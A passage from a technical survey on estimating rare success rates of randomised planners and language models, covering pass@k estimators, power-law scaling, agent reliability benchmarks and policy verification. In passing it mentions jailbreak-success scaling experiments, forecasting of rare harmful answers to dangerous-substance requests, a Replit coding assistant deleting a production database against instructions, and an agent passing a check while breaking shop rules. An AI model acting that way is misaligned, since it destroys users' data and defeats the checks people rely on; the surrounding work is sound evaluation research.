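On the example level with six successes, the best cutoff was based on three of them. The search needs an estimated 100,000 expansions with that cutoff, but the interval runs from about 35,000 to 480,000 and does not account for choosing the cutoff from the same runs.

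The relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes. Measuring *q* to within about 10% therefore takes around 100 successes, or 20,000 runs if *q* is 0.5%.

It also matters when the experimenter stops. Someone who stops at the first success, after *N* runs, might report 1/*N* as the success rate. On average this gives

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{q}{1-q}\,\ln\frac{1}{q},$$

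which is 4.7% when the true *q* is 1%. Continuing until there are *r* successes, with *r* at least 2, and reporting (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1) removes this bias.

### Predicting a runtime distribution from the instance

All of these estimates require many runs on the instance in question. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter tried to avoid this in 2018 with DistNet, a neural network that predicts the runtime distribution of a new instance from its features, such as the size of a formula. The user picks a family of distributions, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the runtime is normally distributed. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units and outputs the parameters of that family. Training maximizes the probability of the observed runtimes under the predicted distributions.

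*Bayes DistNet* (Tuero and Buro, 2021) adapted this design for cases with few or censored runs. Its network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To make a prediction, the program draws 16 sets of weights, and each set produces one predicted runtime. Together, these runtimes give the predicted distribution.

A run that finishes at time *t* contributes the density *f*(*t*) to the likelihood. A run censored at *t* contributes the survival function *S*(*t*), the probability of lasting longer than that. With *δ* = 1 for a finished run and 0 for a censored one, the contribution is

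$$f(t)^{\delta}\, S(t)^{1-\delta}.$$

Tuero and Buro tested both networks on the solver Clasp, running factorisation problems written as SAT formulas, and on the local-search planner LPG, running a travel-planning problem. They trained the networks on a few runs per instance, then compared their predictions for other instances with 100 observed runs of each. The table gives the largest vertical gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions for the lognormal versions of the networks, with censored runs included in DistNet's training as well.

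| Training runs per instance | Clasp: DistNet | Clasp: Bayes DistNet | LPG: DistNet | LPG: Bayes DistNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8, with 40% censored | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 8, with 80% censored | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Bayes DistNet was clearly better than DistNet with few or heavily censored runs, and the two were about equal with 16 complete runs. Its predictions also gave some sign that an instance was unfamiliar. When Tuero and Buro shifted an instance's features far outside the training range, Bayes DistNet's predictions spread out, while DistNet's stayed narrow.

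### Why rare short runs are hard to predict

Even the best of these results has a gap of about 0.25, so at some runtime the predicted share of finished runs is wrong by about 25 percentage points. On the invented left heavy-tailed level, only 4% of runs finish within 300,000 expansions. Predicting that no run finishes in that range would give a gap of only 0.04 there, but would be useless for choosing a cutoff.

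The training data may also contain no short runs. If *q* is 4%, eight runs on a level include no success 72% of the time. The network would then have to learn from other levels that short runs are possible, and the features would have to distinguish the levels that have them.

The usual families of distributions also have the wrong shape. A lognormal distribution can't have a flat stretch like the one on the invented level. A lognormal with 4% of runs below 2,000 expansions and only 5% below 300,000 would be so wide that 2.8% of runs would take less than one expansion.

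Lorenz and Nickerl (2019), in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, measured how much speedup can be lost when restart cutoffs are calculated from a fitted distribution instead of the observed runs. They ran probSAT, a local search solver, 300 times on each of 1,632 random 3-SAT instances. A Weibull distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test on 94% of the instances. Restarting at the best cutoff in the observed runs made the solver 1.39 times as fast on average, but cutoffs calculated from the Weibull fits made it only 1.17 times as fast. Choosing whichever of three distribution families gave the largest speedup on each instance raised this to 1.30.

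Lorenz and Nickerl suggest that the fitted curves were too smooth, and note that their sampling gave little information about very short runs. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, because they used the same runs to choose the best observed cutoff and to evaluate it. But the goodness-of-fit test would not have caught a missing left tail. With 300 runs, it rejects a fixed distribution only if the gap between that distribution and the data is above about 0.08, so a curve could leave out a group of short runs that made up 4% of the total and still pass.

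They also trained a system to predict the family and its parameters for new instances. The resulting cutoffs made probSAT 1.06 times as fast overall and more than 1.21 times as fast on hard instances. For left heavy tails, it might be easier to fix a cutoff and train a network to predict *q* directly, since the network would not have to model the rest of the distribution.

### Repeated attempts by language models

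Researchers who test language models face the same estimation problem. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to its probabilities, so another attempt at the same task can have a different result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

The pass@*k* of a benchmark is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over its tasks. It does not account for the computation each attempt uses, but if every run has the same cutoff, it is also the expected share of instances that *k* runs solve.

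The obvious estimate replaces *q* with the observed success rate. It is too low on average for *k* > 1, because the formula curves downward as *q* increases. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularised a better estimate in 2021. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, it is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. All *k* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the expected value of this share is also (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five contain the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.1 for *q* instead gives 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%.

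This estimator requires at least *k* attempts per task, so 200 attempts can't give an estimate of pass@1,000. It also gives zero for any task with no successes, but it is still unbiased because samples with a success overestimate pass@*k* on average by enough to compensate.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many tasks the models of that time could solve with repeated attempts. They used up to 10,000 attempts per task in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 per task in software repair. The last column of this table shows what pass@*k* would be if every task had the same *q*.

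| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts | If every task had the same *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | over 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software repair | 15.9% | 56% (250) | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts helped greatly, but much less than the average success rate would suggest. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which studies language models with a limited number of tokens per answer, warns that computing pass@*k* from the average success rate *q* can overstate it when success rates differ between tasks.

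Every Pythia model failed every programming task in all 10,000 attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper limit for *q* on each task is 0.03%, so *q* could still be above zero.

A successful attempt is also useful only if someone can recognise it. On mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's pass@*k* rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used majority voting or a learned scoring model to select the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Sokoban solutions and formal proofs avoid this problem because a computer can check them.

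### Equal pass@1, opposite pass@100

Benchmarks with the same average *q* can differ greatly, as three invented examples with an average of 10% show. On the first, every task has a *q* of 10%. On the second, the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. On the third, *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 2.7, so it varies continuously from 0 to 1, with many values near zero.

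| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same *q* on every task | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 100% |
| Always or never solved | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Beta distribution | 10% | 39% | 68% | 84% |

A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish between these benchmarks. The first two match the cases contrasted in the opening section, a randomised program on one left heavy-tailed level and a deterministic program on many levels.

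On the third benchmark, each further tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of unsolved tasks. Brown and colleagues found similar behavior in many of their experiments, where the logarithm of pass@*k* roughly followed a power law in *k*. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly for a Llama model writing formal proofs.

### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising here because the failure rate on any single task, (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, falls exponentially with *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the power law to differences between tasks.

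Let *ρ*(*q*) be the density of success chances over the tasks, and suppose that near zero it behaves like *Cq*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, with *C* and *b* positive. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^k \rho(q)\,dq \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty q^{\,b-1} e^{-kq}\,dq.$$

The approximation works for large *k* because the model almost always solves tasks with *q* well above 1/*k*, so only small values of *q* contribute. For those, (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−*kq*</sup>. Substituting *u* = *kq* gives

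$$C k^{-b} \int_0^\infty u^{\,b-1} e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where Γ(*b*) is a constant, the value of the last integral. The failure rate therefore falls like *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>. In other words, the tasks that remain unsolved after *k* attempts are mostly those with *q* below about 1/*k*, and the share of such tasks falls as a power of *k*.

If *q* is uniform between 0 and 1, then *b* = 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). After 99 attempts, 1% of tasks remain unsolved. If *b* = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in attempts reduces the failure rate only tenfold.

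Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the failure rate implies this kind of density near zero. If every task has a *q* above some minimum, the failure rate falls exponentially instead. This explains the exception in experiments on jailbreaking (getting a model to give answers it is trained to refuse), where one Llama model's failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every prompt in that test succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. If the model can never solve some tasks, the failure rate stops falling when only those are left.

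For Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, the fitted exponent rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. These exponents describe the negative logarithm of pass@*k*, which approximates the failure rate only when most tasks are solved. The smallest model's fitted curve still has a failure rate of about 74% after 10,000 attempts. Because the theorem applies in the limit of large *k*, this model's exponent may not describe the success chances closest to zero.

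### A tail over tasks

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the many small values of *q* as a left tail in the distribution of success chances over tasks. The left tail in Feng and colleagues' work on Sokoban is instead in the distribution of runtimes over repeated runs on one level. Many tasks with a tiny *q* slow progress on a benchmark, whereas many short runs on a hard level make it easier to solve.

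The power law is closer to a right heavy tail. If *K* is the number of attempts needed on a randomly chosen task, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is the probability that *K* is greater than *k*. This probability falls like *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>, so the mean of *K* is infinite if *b* is at most 1. But on any single task with a positive *q*, the mean number of attempts is 1/*q*.

So a power law in pass@*k* is not evidence of left heavy-tailed runtimes. Even if every Sokoban level had exponential runtimes, the share of unsolved levels could still follow a power law because some levels are much harder than others.

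### Forecasting the most likely failures

The power law depends on the tasks with the smallest success chances. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead studied the queries with the largest chances, where a "success" is a harmful response that the developer wants to prevent. They aimed to test a model on a few hundred queries and forecast whether any of many thousands of similar queries would produce such a response.

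They write *p* for the chance that a query produces the behavior, and transform it to *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, which describes the maximum of many random values, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above *ψ* is roughly linear in *ψ* when *ψ* is large. They fit a line to the ten highest values of *ψ* in the test and extend it to higher values. The fitted line implies that −ln *p* for the highest-risk query falls as a power of the number of queries.

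For example, suppose the highest *p* is typically *e*<sup>−10</sup> (0.0045%) among 100 queries and *e*<sup>−5</sup> (0.67%) among 1,000. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so extrapolating gives a forecast of *e*<sup>−2.5</sup> (8%) among 10,000 queries and *e*<sup>−1.25</sup> (29%) among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared it with a forecast based on a normal distribution fitted to all the values of *ψ*.

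| Forecasts of the highest *p* | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Most forecasts were closer, with 72% within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore more useful for comparing risks than for reliably estimating a single one.

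The errors were much smaller when *p* was larger. In a test that estimated each *p* from 100 or 500 sampled answers, the average error was 0.17 powers of ten. All the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They can also change a lot from one test set to another because they use only ten values.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate a *p* of one in a billion for a specific harmful answer without sampling it, because a language model assigns a probability to any given answer. Search experiments usually lack this advantage, though if a planner samples actions from a fixed policy, the product of a known solution's action probabilities is a lower limit for *q*. Feng and colleagues' best-first search with dropout allows no such calculation, so an experimenter has to count successes.

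### Extrapolating pass@*k*

Fitting a straight line to observed pass@*k* values on log-log axes and extending it is a simple forecasting method that often fails, for reasons Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The observed values all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also apply only at values of *k* beyond the observed range. Some of the forecasts were success rates above 100%.

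Their method assumes that *q* has a beta distribution over the tasks, with density proportional to *q*<sup>*α*−1</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>*β*−1</sup>. It finds the *α* and *β* that make the observed success counts most probable, then calculates pass@*k* for any *k*. Near *q* = 0, this density has the form in Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, with *b* = *α*. The program gives each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. It does this because attempts at easy tasks add little information about pass@*k* at large *k*.

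In one simulation, they drew the success chances of 64 tasks uniformly between 0 and 1 and forecast pass@1,000 from 256 attempts in total. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the older method to estimate the exponent and had not designed it to forecast pass@*k*.

| Method | Equal attempts per task | More attempts on hard tasks |
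|---|---|---|
| Older method | 17 | 5 |
| Kazdan and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This simulation suits the new method, because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution with *α* = *β* = 1. On real benchmarks in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, the method's forecasts were also the closest to the results of 10,000 attempts per task. For some models, its squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' error.

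The hardest part is telling a tiny *q* from zero. Suppose a model easily solves 50 of 100 tasks and fails 100 attempts on each of the others. If *q* is zero on those 50, pass@10,000 is 50%. If *q* is 0.01% on each, pass@10,000 is about 82%, but there is still a 61% chance that all 5,000 attempts fail. A beta distribution assumes that no task has a *q* of exactly zero. In a simulation where half of the tasks were impossible, Kazdan and colleagues found that their forecasts were too high when they divided attempts equally among tasks, and improved quickly when they concentrated attempts on the hard ones. Their real data could not test forecasts for *q* below about one in 10,000.

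In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) allow a mixture of up to four beta distributions and add confidence intervals. They used 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, with 80 attempts per task, and predicted results for 60 attempts from five or ten. For the average of pass@1 to pass@60, the mixture's average error with ten attempts per task was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for putting each task's observed success rate into the formula. For the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, the errors were 4.9 and 12.0 points.

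On a mathematics contest with 30 tasks, Tironi and colleagues calculated intervals from five attempts per task. These contained the result from 80 attempts for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. Once there were about 40 attempts per task, the simpler formula was more accurate than the mixture for the average of pass@1 to pass@60. These tests provide little information about tasks with a *q* far below 1%, because the reference was only 80 attempts per task.

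The same methods could be used on repeated runs of Sokoban levels. Feng and colleagues' 200 runs per level are enough to estimate pass@*k* directly up to *k* = 200. Beyond that, the forecast depends on the levels with no successes. Suppose *q* averages 10% over a set of levels, and one level has failed 200 times. The table gives that level's chance of at least one success in another 1,000 runs under three assumptions about the set.

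| Distribution of *q* over levels | Levels with no success in 200 runs | Chance of success in 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, parameters 1 and 9 | 4% | 83% |
| Beta, parameters 0.3 and 2.7 | 26% | 41% |
| Always or never solved | 90% | 0% |

The failed level has the same record in all three cases. The experimenter can tell the cases apart only by the share of other levels with no successes, which differs widely between them. If the failed level comes from a different design or is much larger than the rest, the results on the other levels may not apply to it.

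## What a user of a learned planner can rely on

Rare lucky runs make some properties of a planner uncertain and leave others untouched. A user may want any of four assurances:

| What the user wants to know | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Is the returned plan correct? | A check of the plan in an exact model of the problem |
| Will the planner find a solution eventually? | A search that covers every reachable state, or restarts with *q* above zero |
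| Will it find one by a deadline? | A good estimate of *q* and enough time for repeated runs |
| Will it also solve the next similar instance? | Tests on many such instances, or a proof that covers them all |

### Checking a lucky plan

A program can replay a 600-move Sokoban plan in a fraction of a second, confirming that every move is legal and that every box ends on a goal cell. The rules of the game determine which states the search can generate, and the network only affects the order in which the search expands them. A bad network can therefore waste time, but it can't make a wrong plan pass the check. A plan from a run that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is as correct as any other, though it may be longer than necessary.

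A plan that passes the check can still fail if the model is inaccurate. For example, a real box might jam halfway through a plan that works in simulation. An inaccurate model can also keep a search from finding any plan. Tuero and colleagues tested HIPS-ε, a planner that searches over states generated by a neural network, some of which the player may be unable to reach. It solved all 100 Sokoban test levels, where the network reproduced states accurately, but only 19 of 100 problems in CraftWorld and none in BoulderDash.

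### What a timeout means

With unlimited time and memory, best-first search solves every solvable Sokoban level, however bad the network is, because a level has finitely many positions and the search eventually expands them all. This guarantee has little practical value, since 20 boxes on 100 floor cells have about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> arrangements, and expanding them all at 37 per second would take some 460 billion years. Restarting with a fixed cutoff loses the guarantee if the cutoff is too short to find any solution, but restarting with growing cutoffs keeps it.

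A run that reaches its limit therefore shows only that this run did not find a solution. To prove a level unsolvable, a program has to search every reachable position or show that no solution exists, for example because a box is stuck in a corner that is not a goal.

Planners have solved several levels that looked hopeless. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2020) used six levels that a benchmark listed as unsolved by any of four specialised solvers, usually with a ten-minute limit. Given up to 24 hours, Sokolution solved one of the six in an hour. The learned planner solved that level and three others.

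Tuero and colleagues' results on hard CraftWorld problems show the same effect with a learned policy. During training, Levin tree search with subgoals solved nine of 10,000 problems, using about 17,000 expansions per problem in total. With a limit of 512,000 expansions, it then solved all 100 test problems, using 396,000 on average.

In *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021) took a 210-step solution that their planner had found and ran Sokolution, a conventional search solver, from different points along it. Sokolution needed 52 seconds from 120 steps before the goal, four hours from 150, and more than 12 hours from 160. The researchers estimated that it would need 682 days for the whole level, although the growth between 120 and 150 steps suggests closer to 35 years. A user therefore can't tell from a 12-hour timeout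 whether the level has a solution.

### The chance of success by a deadline

If the user has time for *m* independent runs, the pass@*k* formula for a single task gives the chance of a solution by the deadline:

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ runs}) = 1 - (1-q)^m.$$

The table uses *q* = 1% and a cutoff of 2,000 expansions. At the speed of Feng and colleagues' search, each run takes about 54 seconds on an eight-core machine.

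| Runs | Chance of a solution | One machine | Fifty machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 18 minutes | 1 minute |
| 100 | 63% | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| 299 | 95% | 4.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| 459 | 99% | 6.9 hours | 9 minutes |

The average number of runs needed is 100, but more than a third of users who stop after 100 runs will have nothing. To fail with probability at most *δ*, the user needs

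$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q},$$

or about 3/*q* runs for a 95% chance.

Uncertainty about *q* lowers the chance of meeting the deadline. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, which still averages 1%. After 299 runs, the chance of success is 45% if *q* is 0.2% and 99.6% if it is 1.8%, so the overall chance is 72%, compared with 95% if *q* were exactly 1%.

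### When the deadline formula fails

The formula assumes independent runs, but runs that use the same network may share a mistake. Suppose that half of all networks trained in a certain way are confidently wrong at an unavoidable step of a level, so that *q* = 0, while the other half have *q* = 2%. Training a new network for every run gives a 1% chance of success per run and a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 runs. Training one network and running it 299 times gives only a 50% chance of at least one success, and further runs barely help.

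With a single network, *q* is exactly zero if the cutoff is too short, dropout never changes a fatal choice, or the level has no solution. In any of these cases, more runs will not solve the level.

The user also needs a reliable way to recognise success. Let *e* be the chance that a run returns a wrong result that the check accepts. If the user stops at the first accepted result, it is correct with probability

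$$\frac{q}{q+e}.$$

With *q* = 1% and *e* = 2%, two-thirds of accepted results are wrong. More runs make the user more likely to accept a result, but they don't reduce that fraction.

Replaying a Sokoban plan makes *e* zero, but it is harder to check the work of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested agents on simulated customer service by comparing the final database with the correct one and looking for required facts in the agent's replies. They note that an agent could pass after returning an order without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules. Checks can also reject correct work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as incorrect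 expected answers.

Finally, repeated runs help only if a failed one does no lasting harm. A planner that pushes a simulated box into a corner loses some expansions, but a robot that does so in a warehouse may block the aisle. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If a failed attempt causes irreversible damage with probability *d*, the chance of succeeding before any damage occurs is

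$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)d}.$$

With *q* = 1%, this is 91% if *d* is 0.1%, but 50% if *d* is 1%. A user can avoid the problem by searching in a simulator and carrying out only the plan that passes the check.

### One deterministic run

A developer who switches off dropout and runs a planner once per level can't see a left heavy tail. Suppose a benchmark has 100 levels, each with *q* = 4%, and a deterministic run on each level behaves like one random draw. The planner solves about four levels. Repeating the test solves the same ones, so the results look stable and the rest of the levels look out of reach.

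The developer now retrains the network slightly. If this amounts to a new draw on each level, the new version also solves about four levels, but probably not the same ones. A comparison would show about four levels lost and four gained, and the developer might look for a cause in the training when the difference was due to chance. Nobody appears to have measured how often a small change to a network has this effect on left heavy-tailed levels.

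Further training can also change *q* systematically. In 2020, Feng and colleagues trained networks on versions of one level with more and more boxes. As the networks improved on the versions with more boxes, their success rates on those with fewer boxes fell. A user who upgrades to a stronger planner therefore can't assume it will still solve everything the old one did.

Even a system that should be deterministic may vary. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and, where a model allowed it, set it to always pick the most probable next token. Outcomes still differed between runs, possibly because rounding errors depend on how a server groups its requests. In a planner, similar errors could change the order of two states with nearly equal scores on the waiting list.

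### Success in any attempt or in every attempt

A user with a reliable check needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@*k*. A company whose agent handles refunds needs it to succeed every time. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^*k* for this purpose, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed on each task, they estimate it as

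$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\!\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but it solved only about 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have solved about 2% of the tasks all eight times. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and much weaker on others.

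*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. It tested 11 models on 323 tasks, with three attempts per task, in simulated versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting planner. An attempt succeeded only if the final database was exactly right.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% |
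| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Opus-4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| Hy3 | 50.2% | 74.3% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of tasks with mixed results, which ranges from 25% for GPT-5.5 to 48% for Hy3. On those tasks, a user who saw only one attempt could have concluded either that the model can do the task or that it can't.

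Each attempt started from a fresh copy of the database. If a user can do the same and can reliably check whether an attempt succeeded, retries can turn a high pass@*k* into dependable service. Without both the reset and the check, the user is limited to one attempt per task, and an agent that succeeds 61% of the time on every task would complete eight tasks in a row only 2% of the time. With both, and up to five attempts per task, it would do so 93% of the time.

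Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy for 15 models released over about two years. For a task with an observed success rate *p̂*, their score is (2*p̂* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the period despite large gains in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

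However, this score doesn't detect rare successes. A task with *q* = 1% has a true score of 0.96, which is nearly perfect, and five attempts will usually all fail and give a score of 1. An agent that almost never succeeds is consistent in the sense that matters for handling refunds, but a user who can make a thousand attempts would still get a solution.

### What a capability test can miss

If a system has a *q* = 1% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a tester who makes 20 attempts will see no success 82% of the time. A user who makes one attempt on each of 1,000 machines will succeed at least once with probability 99.996%. If the task is dangerous, a test with no successes gives false reassurance.

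After 20 failures, the 95% upper limit for *q* is 14%. A stricter test would ask how likely a user with *M* attempts is to succeed. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, the tester needs

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\,M \approx 58M$$

attempts without a success. For a user with 1,000 attempts, that is 58,000 failures. Testers can rarely afford so many, which is why methods that forecast rare success from smaller samples matter here.

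The value of *q* also depends on the tools and the cutoff. When Zheng and colleagues let the models write code that called the same tools, Gemini-3.5-Flash's single-attempt success rate rose from 42.6% to 62.5%. A user with better tools than the tester may have a much higher *q*, which the tester could not discover by making more attempts with their own tools.

How much a user gains from repeated attempts depends on how easily they can recognise a success. If each attempt has a *q* = 1% chance of succeeding, a thousand attempts give about ten good results and 990 bad ones. The bad ones hardly matter if the user can test results automatically, as with a password or a formal proof, but a *q* of 1% may be of little use if each test takes a month in a laboratory.

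### Testing and verifying learned policies

Some systems follow a learned policy without first searching for a complete plan. These systems carry out the policy's bad decisions, so researchers try to find such decisions before anyone uses the policy.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that the most mature verification tools check one decision at a time. For example, they might try to prove that a robot never moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with limited sensor noise. One method encodes the network and the negation of the requirement as logical constraints. If no input satisfies all of them, the requirement holds. These tools don't check what happens after the decision, so in Sokoban they could show that a policy never pushes a box into a corner with no goal square, but not that it avoids a dead end that takes 40 moves to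 develop.

Vinzent and colleagues (2022) included later states by grouping them into abstract states that cover everything the policy could reach. If none of these abstract states is unsafe, the policy cannot reach an unsafe real state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method only works if the user has the network's weights and a formal model of the problem, and supplies the properties that define the groups.

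Testing looks for individual mistakes instead of proving that there are none. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) builds on a testing method by Jain and colleagues for problems where an action can have several outcomes. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever the outcomes. A *fault* is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. The method runs the learned policy, collects paths that end in failure, and determines which states along them were safe. This locates the fault, which a developer can use to repair the policy.

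The difficult step is deciding whether a state is safe. Jain and colleagues' algorithm, TarjanSafe, is fast on most of their benchmarks, but Schmalz and Jain found problems where it has to follow every possible path. One with 30 layers has only 62 states but more than a billion paths. Another algorithm works backwards from all the failure states in linear time, but there are usually too many failure states for this to be practical. Schmalz and Jain's new algorithm, iPI, starts from an existing policy and changes it only where it finds unsafe states. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks, and its advantage grew exponentially with problem size on a version of the game Flappy Bird.

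A policy can be safe in this sense without reaching the goal. For example, a Sokoban policy that walked in circles forever would have no faults. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) gives conditions for solving an instance: the policy must always offer an action until it reaches the goal, never enter a dead end, and never continue forever.

For some families of problems, researchers can prove that a policy meets such conditions on every instance. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) proves this for all solvable instances of a problem about an acrobat who can fall from a beam and break a leg. A user of that policy knows that it will solve the next solvable instance. No comparable proof exists for the network that guides Feng and colleagues' Sokoban search.

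Without a proof, the user has to rely on statistics. If a planner solves 95 of 100 new levels by the deadline, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 89% to 98%. This estimate applies to the next level only if that level comes from the same source as the test levels.

A test also needs instances that are known to be solvable. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which diagnoses failures in agents, supplies a reference solution and a checker with every test, and validates both before testing the agent. Metamorphic testing instead compares results on related problems. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies it to agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. For example, if a planner solves a Sokoban level, the same plan still works after someone replaces an inner wall with floor, so a failure on the changed level is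 due to the planner. For a randomised planner, the tester should compare success rates, because a single failure may be due to chance.

### Training on rare successes

The solution from a lucky run can also serve as training data, which can make later runs less dependent on luck. If training on it raises *q* from 1% to 5%, the average number of runs needed to find a solution falls from 100 to 20.

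In 2022, Feng and colleagues suggested using left heavy tails in this way, with many searches running in parallel and sharing any solution they find, but they did not test the idea in that study. With 100 levels at *q* = 1% and 100 runs on each, about 63 of the levels would be solved at least once.

Their earlier experiments used a related method for levels that a search was too unlikely to solve even by luck. In 2020, they trained a separate network for each level, starting with versions that had only two of the boxes and two of the goals. A search with an untrained network could solve some of these versions. They trained the network on the results and added boxes as it improved.

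Some of the smaller versions were unsolvable, for instance because the chosen box and goal were in different rooms. A low success rate could therefore mean either a weak network or unsolvable levels. For this reason, the training procedure added a box once the success rate had stopped improving for five rounds, instead of waiting for it to reach a fixed value. For one 16-box level, a network trained on versions with up to 13 boxes could already solve the full level. The four levels that were solved took between 9 and 23 hours each.

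In the 2021 study, Feng and colleagues automated the choice of training levels. The program keeps a running average *h* of each level's past results (1 for success and 0 for failure) and rewards itself for choosing a level whose new result differs from that average:

$$r = (\text{result} - h)^2.$$

If *h* has settled near the true success rate *q*, the average reward is about *q*(1 − *q*). This is 0.25 at *q* = 50% but 0.01 at *q* = 1%, so the program spends most of its effort on levels it solves about half the time. Solving a level it rarely solves earns a reward close to 1 and makes the program temporarily more likely to choose that level.

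They tested this on 225 levels that none of four specialised solvers had solved:

| Method | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice of smaller versions | 30 |
| With a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states | 52 |
| With a graph neural network as well | 72 |
| With automatic choice of training levels | 115 |
| With one network trained on all 225 levels | 146 |
| With 3,137 easier levels added | 179 |

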